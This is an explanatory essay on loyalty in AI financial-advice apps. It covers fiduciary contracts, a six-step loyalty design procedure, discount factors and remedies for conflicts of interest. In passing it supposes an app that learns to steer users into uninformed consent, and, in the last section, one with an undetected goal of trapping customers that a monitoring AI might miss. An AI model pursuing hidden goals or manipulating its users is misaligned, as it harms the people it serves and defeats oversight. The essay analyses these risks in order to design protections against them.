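The contract also relies on an American rule about electronic transactions. Under the contract's interpretation, the provider must let the user review and correct a transaction before it becomes final, or she may reject it. A provider can skip the confirmation to do more business, but it then risks having to refund her, which gives it a reason to ask about large or unusual transactions. The rule is much less useful for half a million small trades, because she will not reject trades she has never noticed.

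A limit also has to apply to the principal's losses. If Ana capped the provider's income from her account at $100 a year, an auditor could check the cap easily, but the app could still sell her bonds at poor prices and cost her $3,000 while earning very little. A limit on the size of each trade would not stop thousands of tiny losses. She could limit her total loss by giving the app only $20,000 and keeping the other $80,000 in fund A, in an account the app could not access. If the app would really have beaten fund A by one percentage point a year, this would cost her about $800 in the first year, but it would protect her even against conflicts that nobody had discovered.

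### Designing the app to be loyal

All these protections assume that the app may be disloyal. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that developers should consider loyalty at the design stage, alongside values such as fairness and privacy. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts users' interests first. They think loyal products would appeal to customers, and discuss ways to encourage such products, from market forces to strong regulation. Market forces can encourage loyalty only if customers can recognise it. Law firms seem able to insist on loyalty when they buy software, but Ana might be more impressed by an app that flattered her.

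Benthall and Shekman offer a more detailed, six-step procedure that a designer or auditor can follow. They treat consent as insufficient when a system's operator owes fiduciary duties to the user. The system must also be loyal, and its interface should ensure as far as possible that users consent only to what is good for them. The table shows the six steps applied to Ana's app.

| Step | What the designer asks | For Ana's app |
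|---|---|---|
| Context | What are the purposes, roles and rules here? | Investment advice and its existing duties |
| Identification | Who are the principals? | The customers, not the funds that pay |
| Assessment | What are their best interests, and how do we know? | When Ana will need the money, and how much |
| Aggregation | Whose interests win if principals disagree? | Who gets the better price when one customer sells to another |
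| Loyalty | Does the system follow those interests? | Whether it chooses fund A when fund B pays |
| Care | How prudent should it be? | How much risk to take with Ana's savings |

The assessment step is difficult because a designer cannot simply copy what users choose. Benthall and Shekman point out that people may want a fiduciary precisely when they cannot act in their own best interests. If Ana has approved every commission so far, an app that learned from her behaviour might infer that she likes commissions. They also warn that a system trained to maximise a measure such as ad clicks can learn to present choices in ways that elicit uninformed consent, even if no one intended it. Developers should therefore avoid rewarding the app for getting Ana's approval.

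Some technical choices can hide a conflict as effectively as a badly worded notice. Many AI systems learn to maximise the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a lower factor makes the future count for less. If Ana put her whole $100,000 in fund B, she would be $23,700 poorer after 20 years than in fund A. With a factor of 0.95 a year, the app would treat that loss as equal to about $8,500 today (23,700 × 0.95²⁰). With a factor of 0.80, the loss would count for only about $270, and almost any short-term advantage would outweigh it. Ana will never see the discount factor, but an auditor who follows the procedure will ask for it, because the procedure includes a question about how heavily the system discounts the future.

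A loyal system may sometimes have to do more than obey. In one of Benthall and Shekman's examples, an email provider keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. Ana's app might similarly delay an order to sell everything during a market panic. But an app that can overrule her for her own good has more power over her. A disloyal provider could use the same excuse to keep her from leaving, so a short delay that she can cancel is safer than a refusal.

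Benthall and Shekman consider such a procedure necessary at best, and never sufficient, for complying with the law, and they do not claim that it guarantees loyalty. A developer could follow every step honestly and still train an app with a goal that nobody had noticed.

The Loyal Agents contract turns similar ideas into promises. The provider must put the user's interests before its own, keep records that can show its compliance, and pay for damage if the agent exceeds its authority. It accepts what the contract calls fiduciary-like duties, which is more than the consumer terms Greenwood surveyed offered. But much of the contract still depends on a capable user. The provider may not recommend products that "primarily benefit the Provider", but it could argue that this allows a fund that gives most of its growth to Ana. It must disclose conflicts before proceeding, which again relies on Ana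 reading notices. She is also responsible for reviewing the agent's actions from time to time, and for the consequences of whatever she authorised. Other language models help score whether the agent has complied, and somebody would have to check that those models are reliable too.

### Protecting Ana from three conflicts

Fund B's payment to the provider is the easiest conflict to deal with, and several remedies would work. One is to make the provider pass the $160 on to Ana. Fund B would then cost her only $40 a year more than fund A, and the provider would have no financial reason to prefer it. If the app still recommended fund B because it suited her other investments, she could take the advice more seriously. An auditor could confirm from the fund's records that the payment had reached her. This is also the conflict that Ana could judge for herself after a short explanation, so a complete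 ban would take away a choice she can make.

Protecting customers is harder when the app arranges trades between them, because nobody may be able to explain the provider's incentives. Ana would gain more from a simpler arrangement than from a better explanation. The provider could charge every customer the same percentage, refuse rebates from trading firms, and use an outside market price whenever one customer sells to another. An auditor could then compare recorded prices with market prices without understanding how the app chooses trades. The app could still give some customers the more promising bonds, so the provider would also need a rule for allocating them, such as random selection. Some of these rules might make trading more expensive. If the provider stopped matching customers with each other, they would have to pay outside dealers instead.

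If no one knows that the app has learned to trap its customers, no one can ban or disclose that goal, and a second AI system may miss it too. Ana can still be protected from its effects. The provider could keep customers' money at a separate bank and let the app buy only investments that any ordinary broker could hold and sell within a day. This would rule out some profitable investments, but the app could not trap customers even if it still had that goal. An auditor could also move a few accounts to another adviser each year and record how long it took and what it cost. If leaving took two days in January and two months in December, customers would have good reason to go, even if nobody could explain what the app was doing.
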